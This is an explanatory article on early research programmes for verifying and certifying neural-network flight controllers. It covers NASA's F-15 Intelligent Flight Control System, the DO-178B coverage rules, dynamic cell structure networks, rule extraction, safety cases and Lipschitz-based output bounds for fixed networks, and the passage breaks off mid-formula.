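# Verification and validation of neural networks used as controllers: the early research programmes

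## Neural networks as controllers, and what certification asks of flight software

A neural network controller uses a neural network, a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are set using data, to compute some or all of the commands that move a machine's actuators. From the late 1990s to 2016, NASA, the US Air Force, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and their contractors studied how to check such a controller well enough to trust it with an aircraft. Networks appealed to engineers because a network can replace a large table of aerodynamic data and use less memory, and because a network that keeps learning in flight can compensate for damage that nobody planned for. However, the accepted way of approving flight software depended on engineers being able to write down in advance what the software should do, and then show that it did that and nothing else.

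### Networks, feedback and gain scheduling

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a number, the weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) describes a flight network whose activation function, f, is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. In a feedforward network no signal loops back, so with fixed weights the output depends only on the present inputs. Applying f lets a large enough network approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, whereas the layers would otherwise be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

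Training sets the weights using an algorithm that runs example inputs through the network, compares each output with the desired one, and works backwards through the layers, adjusting every weight to reduce the error. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) describes an example from outside flight control, a network from Goodrich and Barron Associates that estimates the fuel in an aircraft's tanks from sensor readings. The conventional method stores a very large lookup table computed from a detailed model of the tanks. The companies trained a network on data from the same kind of model, froze the weights, checked the result on separate data, and then showed mathematically that the output could not change abruptly between the test points.

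A pre-trained network's weights stay fixed in use, while those of an online-learning network keep changing as it operates. Mackall and colleagues equate online learning with learning without a teacher. But a network can also learn in flight from the difference between the aircraft's actual motion and the motion specified by a reference model, which Wilkinson and colleagues count as supervised learning.

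A flight controller reads sensors, compares the aircraft's motion with the pilot's command, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference, called the error. It repeats this many times a second, each time measuring how the aircraft has responded. Engineers call the aircraft and its actuators the plant, and the controller and plant acting on each other the closed loop. In the simplest controller, the surface command is the error multiplied by a fixed number, the gain. The aircraft is sluggish if the gain is too low, and overshoots and oscillates if it is too high.

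The right gain depends on the flight condition, because the same deflection has far more effect in fast, dense air than in slow, thin air. Engineers usually handle this with gain scheduling. They design a separate set of gains for each of many combinations of speed, altitude and configuration, store the sets in a table, and program the flight computer to look up the right one. At any single condition the result is an ordinary fixed controller. Jacklin (2008) points out in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that engineers can therefore check each set by simulation and flight test with long-established methods. Calise and Rysdyk object in *Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control using Neural Networks* that the work is tedious, and that the good properties each design has at its own point may not hold for the blended controller across the whole flight envelope. Damage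 is a harder problem because no finite table can cover every case. A control surface can jam at any angle, and a wing can lose any fraction of its area.

A gain-scheduled controller selects among values that engineers chose beforehand, so it does not count as adaptive. An adaptive controller adjusts its values according to how well it is performing.

### Dynamic inversion with a neural correction

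Most of the programmes studied a design in which the controller holds a model of the aircraft and solves it backwards. Calise and Rysdyk, who applied the design to the XV-15 tiltrotor, start from a linear model:

a = A₁ω + A₂x + Bδ

Here a is the aircraft's angular acceleration, ω its rotation rates, x slower quantities such as its velocity, and δ the control deflections. The matrices A₁ and A₂ give the acceleration that comes from the aircraft's existing motion, and B gives the acceleration that each control adds. To obtain a desired acceleration d, the controller solves for the deflections:

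δ = B⁻¹(d − A₁ω − A₂x)

With a perfect model, the aircraft would accelerate by exactly d. The matrices are only estimates, so it accelerates by d + ε, where ε is the inversion error. The network continuously estimates ε, and the controller subtracts this estimate, ν, from the acceleration it requests. The designer can therefore use an approximate model at a single operating point and have the network correct for its errors at other operating points.

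NASA put a version of this design on a modified F-15 in its Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) project. In 2006 Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues published simulator runs in which, 11 seconds into the flight, the right stabilator (one of the F-15's two moving tailplanes) jams 4 degrees from its trimmed position.

Suppose the pilot now moves the stick sideways. A reference model converts the stick movement into a desired roll rate, with a desired pitch rate of zero. The inversion then computes deflections from a B matrix that still describes two working stabilators. Only the left one moves, so the aircraft pitches as well as rolls. The difference between the desired and measured rates goes to a conventional controller, which responds to the present error and its accumulated sum, and to three small online-learning networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw. Eighty times a second,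 an adaptation law changes each network weight by an amount that grows with the error and with the input term that the weight multiplies, while a damping term restrains the weights' growth. The networks output extra angular accelerations, which the inversion converts into new commands for the surfaces. No part of this loop has to detect the jam or measure the surface's position.

The networks made little difference just after the jam. Once the stick movements resumed, at 16 seconds, the networks cut the disturbance in normal acceleration during a roll by about 40 percent. Burken and colleagues also simulated an aerodynamic failure by reversing and halving the normal movement of the canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing. Without the networks, the aircraft stayed stable but overshot two or three times after each command. With them, its pitch rate followed the command closely by the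 third stick input. All the stick movements were scripted, and none were meant to level the aircraft. The runs therefore compare the controller with and without its networks, but provide little evidence of how a pilot would have coped.

A higher adaptation gain makes the networks' weights change faster, but Burken and colleagues warn that too high a gain causes large transients in the networks' outputs, because the weights can spike or even change sign before they settle.

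### What there is to check

Mackall and colleagues define verification as building the product right and validation as building the right product. If a network's output must stay within 5 percent of wind-tunnel data, verification means showing that it does. Validation means determining whether 5 percent is good enough for the aircraft to fly well, and whether the wind-tunnel data describe the real aircraft. Jacklin, however, uses "validation" for testing the finished code against the software requirements, which many engineers would call verification.

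Checking a network's output is also a different task from checking the closed loop. An engineer can compare a fixed network with known correct values at ten thousand points and find a small error at every one. How much that error matters depends on what the loop does with it. For the tiltrotor's pitch angle, Calise and Rysdyk derive an equation of this form, in which e is the gap between the commanded and actual angle, e′ and e″ are its first and second rates of change, and k₀ and k₁ are controller gains:

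e″ + k₁e′ + k₀e = ν − ε

If the network cancels the inversion error exactly, the right-hand side is zero and the gap decays to zero. Otherwise, the remaining error continues to disturb the loop. For example, k₀ = 4 and k₁ = 0.8 give a lightly damped loop. A steady remaining error of 1 degree per second squared holds the pitch angle 0.25 degrees off. If the error instead oscillates with the same amplitude at 2 radians per second, the loop's natural frequency, the pitch angle oscillates with an amplitude of about 0.63 degrees. An output check that records only the size of the error would not distinguish between these cases.

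The leftover error also depends on the aircraft's motion, which it affects in turn. In the Georgia Tech design that Calise and Rysdyk describe, the network's inputs include a command signal that contains the network's own output. A small error can therefore grow as it passes around the loop, and only an analysis or test of the whole loop can rule that out. If the network learns online, its weights are also part of the loop. They change over time and may not settle.

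### How DO-178B works

Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance that an aircraft or its equipment meets the safety rules. For most of this period, the central document for software was DO-178B, guidance issued in 1992 by RTCA, an association of aeronautical organisations. Developers may in principle satisfy the FAA another way, but Jacklin notes that nobody had defined one, so developers generally treated the guidance as a requirement.

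The process begins with a safety assessment of the system that contains the software. Engineers assign the software a level based on how severe the consequences would be if it misbehaved, from A for catastrophic failures down to E for failures with no effect on safety. Level A has 66 objectives by the count in AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, and lower levels have fewer.

Engineers write requirements before code. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to implement them. Engineers then derive tests from the requirements and record which requirement each test checks. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that tests written from the code are inadequate because they cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement.

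Tests written from requirements can miss code that no requirement mentions, so engineers measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Code that the tests never reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that should not be there. The measure gets stricter with the level. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires each condition inside a decision to change the outcome by itself.

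For an alarm that should sound if A or B is true, one test with only A true and another with both false achieve decision coverage, but a faulty program that ignored B would pass both. MC/DC adds a test with only B true. For a decision with n inputs, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of five level A avionics units in which two expressions had 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 inputs at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years.

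The table sets these coverage rules beside the failure probabilities in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on how manufacturers of transport aircraft can show that their systems are safe.

| Severity of the failure | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Software level | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
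| Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | Statement and decision |
| Major | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | Statement |
| Minor | about 10⁻³ or less | D | None |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | Outside DO-178B |

A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion, applies to each such failure condition separately. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours, so a condition at the limit would occur an expected 0.09 times over the fleet's life. The FAA also expresses the requirement in words, as a failure that is not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type.

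The number dates from Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They then assumed no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and divided the rate equally among them, which left 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA does not treat the result as a target for accident rates, and meeting it is not enough, because as a rule no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. Jammed control surfaces like those in the F-15 simulation come under a separate rule, but a harmful command from the software responding to the jam would still be a system failure.

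No one can demonstrate a software failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by running the software and counting failures, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level for either ordinary or fault-tolerant software. DO-178B relies on rigorous development instead of measured reliability, and its successor, DO-178C, kept that approach. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* dates the revision to December 2011 and describes modest changes to the core, with new supplements on subjects such as formal methods. The FAA's 2024 circular still lists DO-178 among its acceptable guidelines.

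### Why a network strains the scheme

A pre-trained network can pass much of this process without anyone learning much about its behaviour. The program that runs it is short and repeatedly multiplies, adds and applies the hyperbolic tangent. It contains hardly any decisions, so a handful of inputs can achieve full coverage, even if the weights are random. The weights determine what the network does, and no programmer wrote them to satisfy a requirement. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that engineers often cannot trace a network to its requirements by inspecting it, and can only demonstrate that it behaves as specified. The training data partly replace written requirements, and reading the code will not reveal that a flight condition is missing from them. Because the function is fixed, however, engineers can test it, analyse its behaviour between the tested points, and know that the same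 function will fly.

An online-learning network removes that assurance. Safety approval assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation, but a learning controller's response an hour into a flight depends on what happened during that hour, including turbulence, sensor noise and any failures. A regulator can examine the learning rule and the starting weights, but not every set of weights the network might later use to move the control surfaces. The requirements are also uncertain. Jacklin observes that a conventional controller has well-known measures of adequate stability, while engineers may have only a rough idea of what to require of a controller meant to handle damage they cannot list. Because the controller can make large, rapid corrections, a malfunction in its learning software could also make a healthy aircraft unflyable.

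## NASA's first neural flight controller and the first guides to checking it, 1997 to 2007

The F-15 simulations described above used the second version of IFCS, in which online-learning networks add corrections to the commanded accelerations. In the first version, networks supplied numbers to a conventional controller's internal model of the aircraft, and the controller calculated its gains from that model, so engineers could compare each number with wind-tunnel data before examining how the aircraft would fly. This project produced NASA's first guide to verifying neural flight software, which concentrates on such comparisons.

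### The first IFCS design

The numbers are stability and control derivatives. A stability derivative is the change in an aerodynamic force or moment per unit change in the aircraft's motion or its angle to the air. A control derivative is the change per unit of control-surface deflection. For example, Cmα relates the pitching moment to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If Cmα is negative, a gust that lifts the nose produces a moment that lowers it.

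A pre-trained network stored 26 of these derivatives for the F-15. In the sample requirements that Mackall and colleagues reproduce, it consists of small subnetworks, each taking three to five inputs from a list of eight: Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip angle and four surface positions. The whole network had to run about 40 times a second and fit in less than 512 kilobytes of permanent memory, with no error larger than about 15 percent of a derivative's range. The software also limited the inputs to the training range. At any speed below Mach 0.2, for example, the network received the value 0.2, so its output was the same as at Mach 0.2.

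The network flew in 1999. Tech Briefs, NASA's technology magazine, reported in 2003 that the network's outputs at first went only to recording instruments. The network then supplied derivatives to the controller at subsonic and supersonic speeds, and the pilot could quickly switch back to the conventional controls. *Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control* (Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak, 2003) reports that pilots found the handling similar to the conventional system's or slightly better. However, the aircraft followed their pitch commands less closely than their roll commands.

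The cause was the training data. Williams-Hayes (2004), in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, explains that engineers had trained the network on data for an F-15 with square engine nozzles, but this aircraft had round ones. Nobody noticed the mismatch until after the flights. It was a failure of validation, and testing the network against its training data could not have exposed it, because the network reproduced those data correctly. When NASA revived the project in 2001, the team chose not to retrain the network so that they could use the error to test the parts of the system that learn in flight.

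The first of those parts, parameter identification, estimates the current derivatives by relating surface movements to the aircraft's response over the last 10 seconds. A shorter window may hold too little information, and a longer one makes the estimates slower to follow a change. The method also fails if the aircraft has hardly moved. The software therefore accepts an estimate only if its standard and relative errors are small, the aircraft has moved enough in the relevant axis, and the estimate has passed the standard-error test for a set number of cycles.

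A pilot's stick movement deflects several surfaces together, which makes their separate effects hard to distinguish. Hageman and colleagues therefore estimated only 13 derivatives in flight and took the other 13 from the pre-trained network. If one of the network's values is wrong, the in-flight estimates shift to compensate.

Parameter identification keeps no record of earlier flight conditions, and in smooth, steady flight it produces no valid estimates at all. The designers added a dynamic cell structure (DCS), an online-learning network, as the memory. It learns the difference between the estimated and stored derivatives:

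Δ = C(estimated) − C(stored), with both taken over the same 10 seconds

The controller then uses the stored value for the present flight condition plus the difference that the DCS recalls for that condition:

C(used) = C(stored, now) + Δ(recalled, now)

With each update, the controller recalculates its feedback gains, which it does ten times a second.

### How a dynamic cell structure learns

A DCS is a set of nodes in the space of possible inputs, here the flight conditions. Each node stores a set of outputs, here the derivative differences. Every input belongs to its nearest node, so the nodes divide the space into regions, and links join nodes whose regions are neighbours. In *Direct Adaptive Aircraft Control Using Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Jorgensen (1997) applied the method to F-15 derivatives at NASA Ames and tested it in simulations that included a locked stabilator,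 a sensor failure and turbulence.

Darrah, Taylor and Skias, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, set out the two rules by which the network learns. For each training input v, the software finds the nearest node and the second nearest. The Hebbian rule gives the link between those two nodes a strength of 1. It multiplies the strength of other links by a forgetting constant α, which is less than 1, and deletes any link that falls below a threshold θ. The Kohonen rule moves the nearest node, and the nodes linked to it, part of the way towards the input:

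change in w = ε(v − w)

Here w is a node's position. The nearest node has one value of ε and its neighbours have another.

Suppose that Mach number is the only input and that there are nodes at Mach 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00. For an input of Mach 0.88, the nearest node is at 0.90 and the second nearest is at 0.80, so the link between them gets a strength of 1. If ε is 0.1 for the nearest node and 0.01 for its neighbours, the nearest node moves to 0.898 and the node at 0.80 moves to 0.8008. The link between 0.90 and 1.00 weakens. With α = 0.9 and θ = 0.3, a link that starts at full strength disappears after 12 successive inputs that do not renew it.

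The network can also grow by adding nodes. NASA's *DCS-Neural-Network Program for Aircraft Control and Testing* describes a program that inserts them according to accumulated error, and in the F-15 version engineers could set the error level that triggers an insertion. Nodes therefore tend to gather where the derivatives change quickly, such as near the speed of sound. Growth makes verification harder because engineers cannot know before the flight how many nodes the network will have or where they will be. From 2003, NASA's contractors studied the network's stability, which includes whether the nodes settle down at all.

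Hageman and colleagues had to change the original program considerably. It held all 26 derivatives in a single network, which trained slowly and let data from one axis disturb another, so they divided it into five networks, one for each force or moment. They also found that the network's output occasionally jumped to a poorly trained node whose stored values were still near zero. To fix this, they copied the first valid difference into every node.

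### The learning system in simulation and flight

Hageman and colleagues tested the combined system by changing Cmα in a simulator. In one run, parameter identification produced its first valid estimate after 4 seconds, and the corrected derivative jumped close to its true value. When the simulated aircraft later slowed smoothly, parameter identification stopped producing valid estimates, but the DCS continued to recall a suitable correction. The network ended that run with 19 nodes and 68 links.

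They then tested the network in closed loop, in a piloted simulation at nearly constant speed and altitude. The pilot moved the stick quickly forwards and backwards before the change in Cmα, after it, and again after the network had learned from one set of pitch, roll and yaw movements. The change made the pitch rate depart noticeably from the command. After learning, the pitch rate followed the command more closely than it had even before the change, probably because the network had also corrected some of the nozzle error. The result is encouraging, but it covers only a single change to one derivative at one flight condition.

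In data recorded on the real aircraft in early 2003, the DCS learned nothing during the first group of stick movements, because speed and angle of attack changed too much within the 10-second window for any estimate to pass the validity tests. This was a weakness, since an aircraft that has just been damaged may well be in a similar state.

In the summer of 2003 the complete system ran on board the F-15 in open loop. The aircraft recorded the DCS outputs and transmitted them to the ground, but the controller did not use them. Williams-Hayes analysed two automated manoeuvres at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, in which the surfaces moved at different frequencies so that the software could separate their effects. The two estimates of the error in Cmα were 0.0025 and 0.0024, more than half the stored value. The estimates for the dependence of vertical force on angle of attack were less consistent,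 at 0.0017 and 0.0030.

Williams-Hayes then added the corrections to a simulation, which brought its response closer to the aircraft's. Standard formulas predicted that the pitch handling would improve from level 2 to level 1, the best grade, and that the average pilot rating would improve by more than 2 points. The system had therefore detected a real error that engineers had left in place. But the corrections were fixed numbers, so the result is little evidence of how the aircraft would behave while the network and the controller were changing together. The later flights with a simulated frozen stabilator used a different network that acts on the commands directly, as Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*.

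### The 2002 guide

Mackall and colleagues wrote their June 2002 guide with this system in mind. They kept the stages of a standard software life cycle and added checks for the network at each one.

At the requirements stage, engineers specify the learning algorithm, the size and layout of the network, the training data, the acceptable error and the rule for stopping training. Mackall and colleagues warn that a network with a low average error may not have learned its whole operating range, so the requirements for flight-critical uses need more measures of performance. They also want the training data to include every variable that affects the aircraft. Data for landing, for instance, must cover flap and landing-gear positions as well as speed, altitude and angle of attack.

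At the design stage, the guide gives a rule of thumb for the number of training examples, N, needed for a network with W weights and a permitted error e:

N ≈ W / e

A network with 200 weights and a permitted error of 1 percent would need about 20,000 examples. The rule does not specify where the examples should lie, so engineers must check separately that the data cover the whole range. A large network can also fit its training data closely and still perform badly on new data, so more weights are not necessarily better.

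Engineers then test the network on separate data, but in the guide's sample data this separation is limited. In the training set, one coefficient is 0.000930 at a sideslip angle of 5 degrees and −0.001758 at 7.5 degrees. The test set gives −0.000415 at 6.25 degrees, almost exactly the average of the two. The other printed test values follow the same pattern, as if they came from straight-line interpolation in the same table. Such a test can show that the network behaves sensibly between its training points, but not that the table is right, because a table for the wrong nozzles would produce equally consistent training and test sets.

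Code checks cover the program that runs the network. Mackall and colleagues report that NASA divided this program into modules so that engineers could test its internal paths. They state that these checks do not cover the network's training. For the DCS, they suggest comparing one version of the program with another, plotting the outputs to inspect them, and examining the whole boundary of each region instead of only its corners and midpoints. The boundaries matter because a small change in input there can select a different node.

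Integration checks look for errors that arise only when the parts work together. For example, parameter identification produces averages over several seconds, while the pre-trained network responds to current conditions. If the software subtracts one from the other without first converting them to the same form, the DCS will learn a difference that does not exist.

Engineers test the closed loop during validation. Under the sample requirements, they disturb all eight network inputs at two flight conditions, for instance changing the angle of attack by up to 2 degrees in quarter-degree steps. They also double and halve three important derivatives. In every case the aircraft must handle acceptably and keep its required stability margins, which measure how much extra gain or delay the loop can tolerate. Mackall and colleagues recommend using the same kind of analysis to choose and justify the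 network's maximum error, with particular care near the speed of sound, where the gains change quickly.

Testing moves from an ordinary workstation through two simulators with increasing amounts of flight hardware to the aircraft itself. Engineers are meant to find as many errors as possible at each step before moving to the next. The sample requirements, however, applied to an experimental aircraft in a limited part of its flight envelope, not including landing. Mackall and colleagues say these requirements contain only some of the information needed for a piloted vehicle in the most demanding software class.

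### Numerical errors in training

Johann Schumann of NASA Ames wrote an appendix to the guide on arithmetic errors. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers can lose the difference between them. For example, ordinary double-precision arithmetic gives zero for (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶. If this happens when a training program subtracts the desired output from the actual one, the computed error is zero and training stops. Schumann also recommended testing library functions such as the exponential over their whole input range, after he had found a fault in one of them on a small embedded computer.

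Poor scaling can cause a similar failure. Schumann trained a network on values from the F-15 project using the program's default rule, which stopped training once the sum of the squared errors fell below 0.001. The program reported success after 100 iterations, but the values were so small that their errors fell below the threshold before the network had learned them. In the guide's sample training set, for example, the eight values of one coefficient at Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4 degrees are no larger in magnitude than about 0.007. A network that output zero for all eight would have a total squared error of about 0.00013, which already meets the stopping rule.

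Sensitivity analysis measures how much each output changes when an input changes slightly. Schumann demonstrated it on a network with two inputs and eight hidden neurons, trained on 656 points from a function with two smooth areas and a steep transition between them, similar to the change near the speed of sound. The sensitivity was low in the smooth areas and high in the transition. Engineers can use these measurements to decide where to test, choosing few points where the function is nearly flat and many where it is steep. They must assume, however, that the network has no abrupt changes between the points where they measured its sensitivity.

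The condition number describes how difficult the training problem is, which depends on how sharply the error curves as the weights change. The Hessian is the matrix of the error's second derivatives with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along its principal directions. Schumann defines the condition number as the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

Consider a network with only two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has two training examples. In one, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the desired output is t₁. In the other, x₁ = 0, x₂ = 100 and the desired output is t₂. Half the sum of the squared errors is:

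E = ½(w₁ − t₁)² + ½(100w₂ − t₂)²

The second derivative is 1 for w₁ and 10,000 for w₂, and the mixed derivatives are zero. These two numbers are therefore the eigenvalues, and the condition number is 10,000.

Gradient descent changes each weight by the slope of the error multiplied by a step size. Here a step size above 0.0002 makes w₂ overshoot by more each time, so training diverges. With a step size of 0.0001, w₂ reaches its best value in a single step, but the error in w₁ shrinks by only 0.01 percent per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. A program that checks for stalled progress might well end training long before w₁ is right. If engineers divide x₂ by 100 before training, both second derivatives become 1, the condition number falls to 1, and a single step of size 1 brings both weights to their best values.

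A high condition number is a reason to doubt the program's report that training has finished, although the condition number alone cannot prove the finished network right or wrong. Schumann makes the same point with three search algorithms on a standard test function. One reached the minimum, another slowed to a halt far from it, and the third diverged. Engineers should therefore find out why training stopped and check whether the weights are at a minimum. If the network learns in flight, the program also needs a limit on iterations so that it finishes in time for the next control cycle.

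Mackall and colleagues wrote that they concentrated on pre-trained networks and included what they then knew about the DCS, but did not cover online learning comprehensively. Schumann added that no standard methods existed even for pre-trained networks, and offered the appendix as a starting point for developing them.

### From a survey to a handbook

A year later, *Verification and validation of neural networks* (Taylor, Darrah and Moats, 2003) surveyed research across aerospace and nuclear engineering. The authors found that testing a network on data similar to its training data was one of the few established methods. They considered it adequate for most applications, but insufficient for certifying complex systems on which safety or a mission depends. They also assessed how well several emerging experimental approaches, none of them dominant, fitted with conventional verification and validation.

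NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Facility had commissioned the Institute for Scientific Research, a contractor in West Virginia, to turn such research into practical guidance. *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks*, edited by Taylor (2006), collects the more promising methods. Separate chapters cover hazard analysis, stability, visualisation, rule extraction, automatic test generation and the assessment of networks while they run. A project would need several of these methods because they check different properties. For instance, a stability analysis may show that a network's weights stay within bounds without showing that its outputs are accurate.

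The following year, *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007) arranged this material as a supplement to IEEE Standard 1012, the general standard for verifying and validating software. It runs from management and acquisition to operation and maintenance, and includes topics that ordinary software projects lack, such as analysing the training set and recording which data and settings produced which network. Engineers need those records to reproduce a network's training, without which they cannot easily work out whether a fault came from the data, the settings or the program.

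With the guidance, engineers could fit each new activity into an accepted process, but it was a supplement to a software standard, not a rule for approving aircraft. General standards for AI have taken much longer. The ISO/IEC (2025) draft technical specification on verification and validation for AI systems came 18 years after the NASA-sponsored guidance.

### Reading a DCS as a set of rules

Of the methods in the handbook, rule extraction addressed the DCS most directly. Darrah and colleagues wanted to turn the trained network into if-then statements that an engineer could compare with written requirements. In their 2004 paper they proceed as follows:

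1. Train the DCS, and record the nearest node for each training input.
2. Put all the inputs that share a nearest node into one group, called a cell.
3. In each cell, find the smallest and largest value of every input variable.
4. Join these ranges with "and" to form the "if" part of a rule.
5. For the "then" part, state the cell's category or, if the outputs are continuous, their ranges.

One rule for the pitching-moment network, with rounded numbers, is that if the Mach number is between 0.739 and 0.774, the altitude between 20,271 and 21,234 feet, the angle of attack between 2.15 and 2.46 degrees, and the sideslip angle between −0.08 and 0.004 degrees, then Cmα is between 0.346 and 0.409. The training data came from an F-15 simulator at West Virginia University.

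An engineer can check such a rule against the specification line by line. For example, if the first nodes start at zero and stay there, a rule may include Mach 0 or an altitude of zero, which lie outside the flight envelope. Hageman and colleagues encountered the same kind of fault when their network's output jumped to untrained nodes. Engineers can also compare neighbouring rules to see whether a derivative changes smoothly between regions. If the network learns online, however, the rules describe it only as it was when they were extracted, so engineers would have to extract them repeatedly to follow its changes.

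The rules reproduce the network imperfectly. Darrah and colleagues first measured agreement on the Iris data, a standard set of measurements from 150 flowers of three species. They trained the DCS on four-fifths of the flowers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every flower had been tested. The rules and the DCS classified 82 percent of the flowers the same way. This is a weak result for a method meant to support approval of a flight controller, especially since the problem has only four inputs and three possible answers.

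Much of the difficulty arises because the rules don't match the shape of the regions they describe. The true region around a node has flat sides that can lie at any angle, whereas a rule describes a box with sides parallel to the axes, just large enough to hold the training inputs in that region. The boxes can overlap or leave gaps. At Mach 0.78 and 21,000 feet, for instance, none of the three rules that Darrah and colleagues print for the pitching-moment network applies. The DCS would still find a nearest node there and produce an output, but an engineer reading those rules would know nothing about that output.

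Darrah and colleagues did not measure the rules' accuracy on the F-15 data, whose outputs are continuous, so they could not simply count matching answers. They considered describing the true regions exactly, but expected the description to be no easier to understand than the network's weights. Rule extraction could therefore help an engineer find a suspicious region, but finding no suspicious rule was poor evidence that the network was safe.

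### Safety criteria and arguments

The American guides mostly specify activities, such as analysing the data, testing the code and running the simulator. British researchers were working on safety cases, in which engineers start with the claim that a system is acceptably safe, divide that claim into smaller ones, and support each with evidence. Fischer's (1997) thesis at Aston University examined how engineers could obtain a safety case for neural network software. It covered two common kinds of network that learn from known answers and excluded unsupervised networks as notoriously difficult. Mackall and colleagues classed the DCS as unsupervised, which places it among the networks the thesis excluded.

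Kurd and Kelly of the University of York proposed more specific criteria in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003). An engineer should be able to argue that the network maps its inputs to outputs correctly, that its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, that it tolerates faults in its inputs, and that it does not produce hazardous outputs. They set out the argument as a diagram connecting each claim to its evidence.

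Many of the checks in the 2002 guide can supply that evidence. Tests on separate data support the claim of a correct mapping, and the tests with disturbed inputs support the claim of fault tolerance. Writing out the argument also makes it easier to see what is missing. For the 1999 network, the claim of a correct mapping needed evidence that the wind-tunnel data described the aircraft that would fly, which good agreement between the network and its data did not provide. A safety case would have given reviewers an explicit claim to challenge, though they might still not have noticed the nozzles.

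The fourth criterion is also stricter than a check on output ranges. Mackall and colleagues describe clipping, which replaces any output beyond a set limit with the limit itself. But a derivative can lie within its overall range and still be dangerously wrong for the current speed and altitude, so engineers have to work out which errors are hazardous in which conditions.

A pre-trained network easily meets the requirement for repeatable behaviour, but a DCS changes its outputs as it learns. Engineers who wanted to use a DCS would have to argue instead that every output it could learn was safe, and neither the York criteria nor the process guides included a method for proving that.

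## Testing a fixed network on a grid or a random sample, 1999 to 2004

Schumann's sensitivity analysis showed engineers where a network's output changes quickly, but they still had to assume that the output did not change abruptly between the points they measured. For pre-trained networks, Radoslaw Zakrzewski of the aerospace company Goodrich removed the need for this assumption by evaluating the network on a regular grid and calculating how far its output could vary between grid points. The number of grid points grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so Zakrzewski later proposed testing at random points, which gives a statistical result instead of a guarantee.

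### Networks that estimate fuel

Zakrzewski developed the method for fuel-gauging networks like the one described earlier, which are estimators, not controllers. Rabelo, Walker and Zakrzewski explain in *Liquid gauging apparatus using a time delay neural network* that no sensor can directly measure the volume or mass of fuel in a moving aircraft, so a gauging system has to infer it from other readings, such as the fuel's height at several probes, its temperature and the aircraft's acceleration. The estimate does not affect the next readings, so an error cannot grow through feedback.

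Zakrzewski's first patent application on the subject, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, dates from December 1999, according to the Global Patent Index (2003). In it, Zakrzewski attributed the networks' reputation for unpredictability to people confusing training with use. Training can be hard to predict, but a network with fixed weights is just a way of storing a function, like a look-up table. If a regulator would accept the table, Zakrzewski argued, it should also accept a network that engineers can show to be equivalent. The argument does not apply to online-learning networks.

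A network can take far less memory than a table. A table with 21 entries along each of five inputs holds about 4.08 million numbers, whereas a network with five inputs and 20 hidden neurons has 141 weights. But the limits of a table's output are easier to verify. An interpolated value always lies between the smallest and largest of the surrounding entries, so an engineer can find the limits by reading the entries. An engineer can't find a network's limits as directly from its weights.

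### Bounding the output between grid points

Zakrzewski obtained the missing limits from the network's Lipschitz constant, K, which caps how fast the output f can change as the input moves from v to z:

|f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K × (distance from v to z)

Engineers can calculate a suitable K from the weights alone. For a network with one hidden layer, one of Zakrzewski's formulas is:

K = s(|a₁|‖w₁‖ + |a₂|‖w₂‖ + … )

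Here s is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent. Each hidden neuron contributes the size of its output weight, a, multiplied by the length of its vector of input weights, w. For example, if a network has one input and two hidden neurons, with input weights of 2 and 1 and output weights of 0.5 and −1, then K is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2.

Now suppose this network's output is 0.50 at one grid point and 0.52 at the next, 0.1 away. Starting from the left-hand point, the output can rise by at most 2 for each unit of distance, and the same limit applies working back from the right-hand point. The two limiting lines cross at 0.61, so the output cannot exceed 0.61 anywhere between the points. The corresponding lines below cross at 0.41. Zakrzewski's general formula gives the same result:

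mean of the corner values ± K × D

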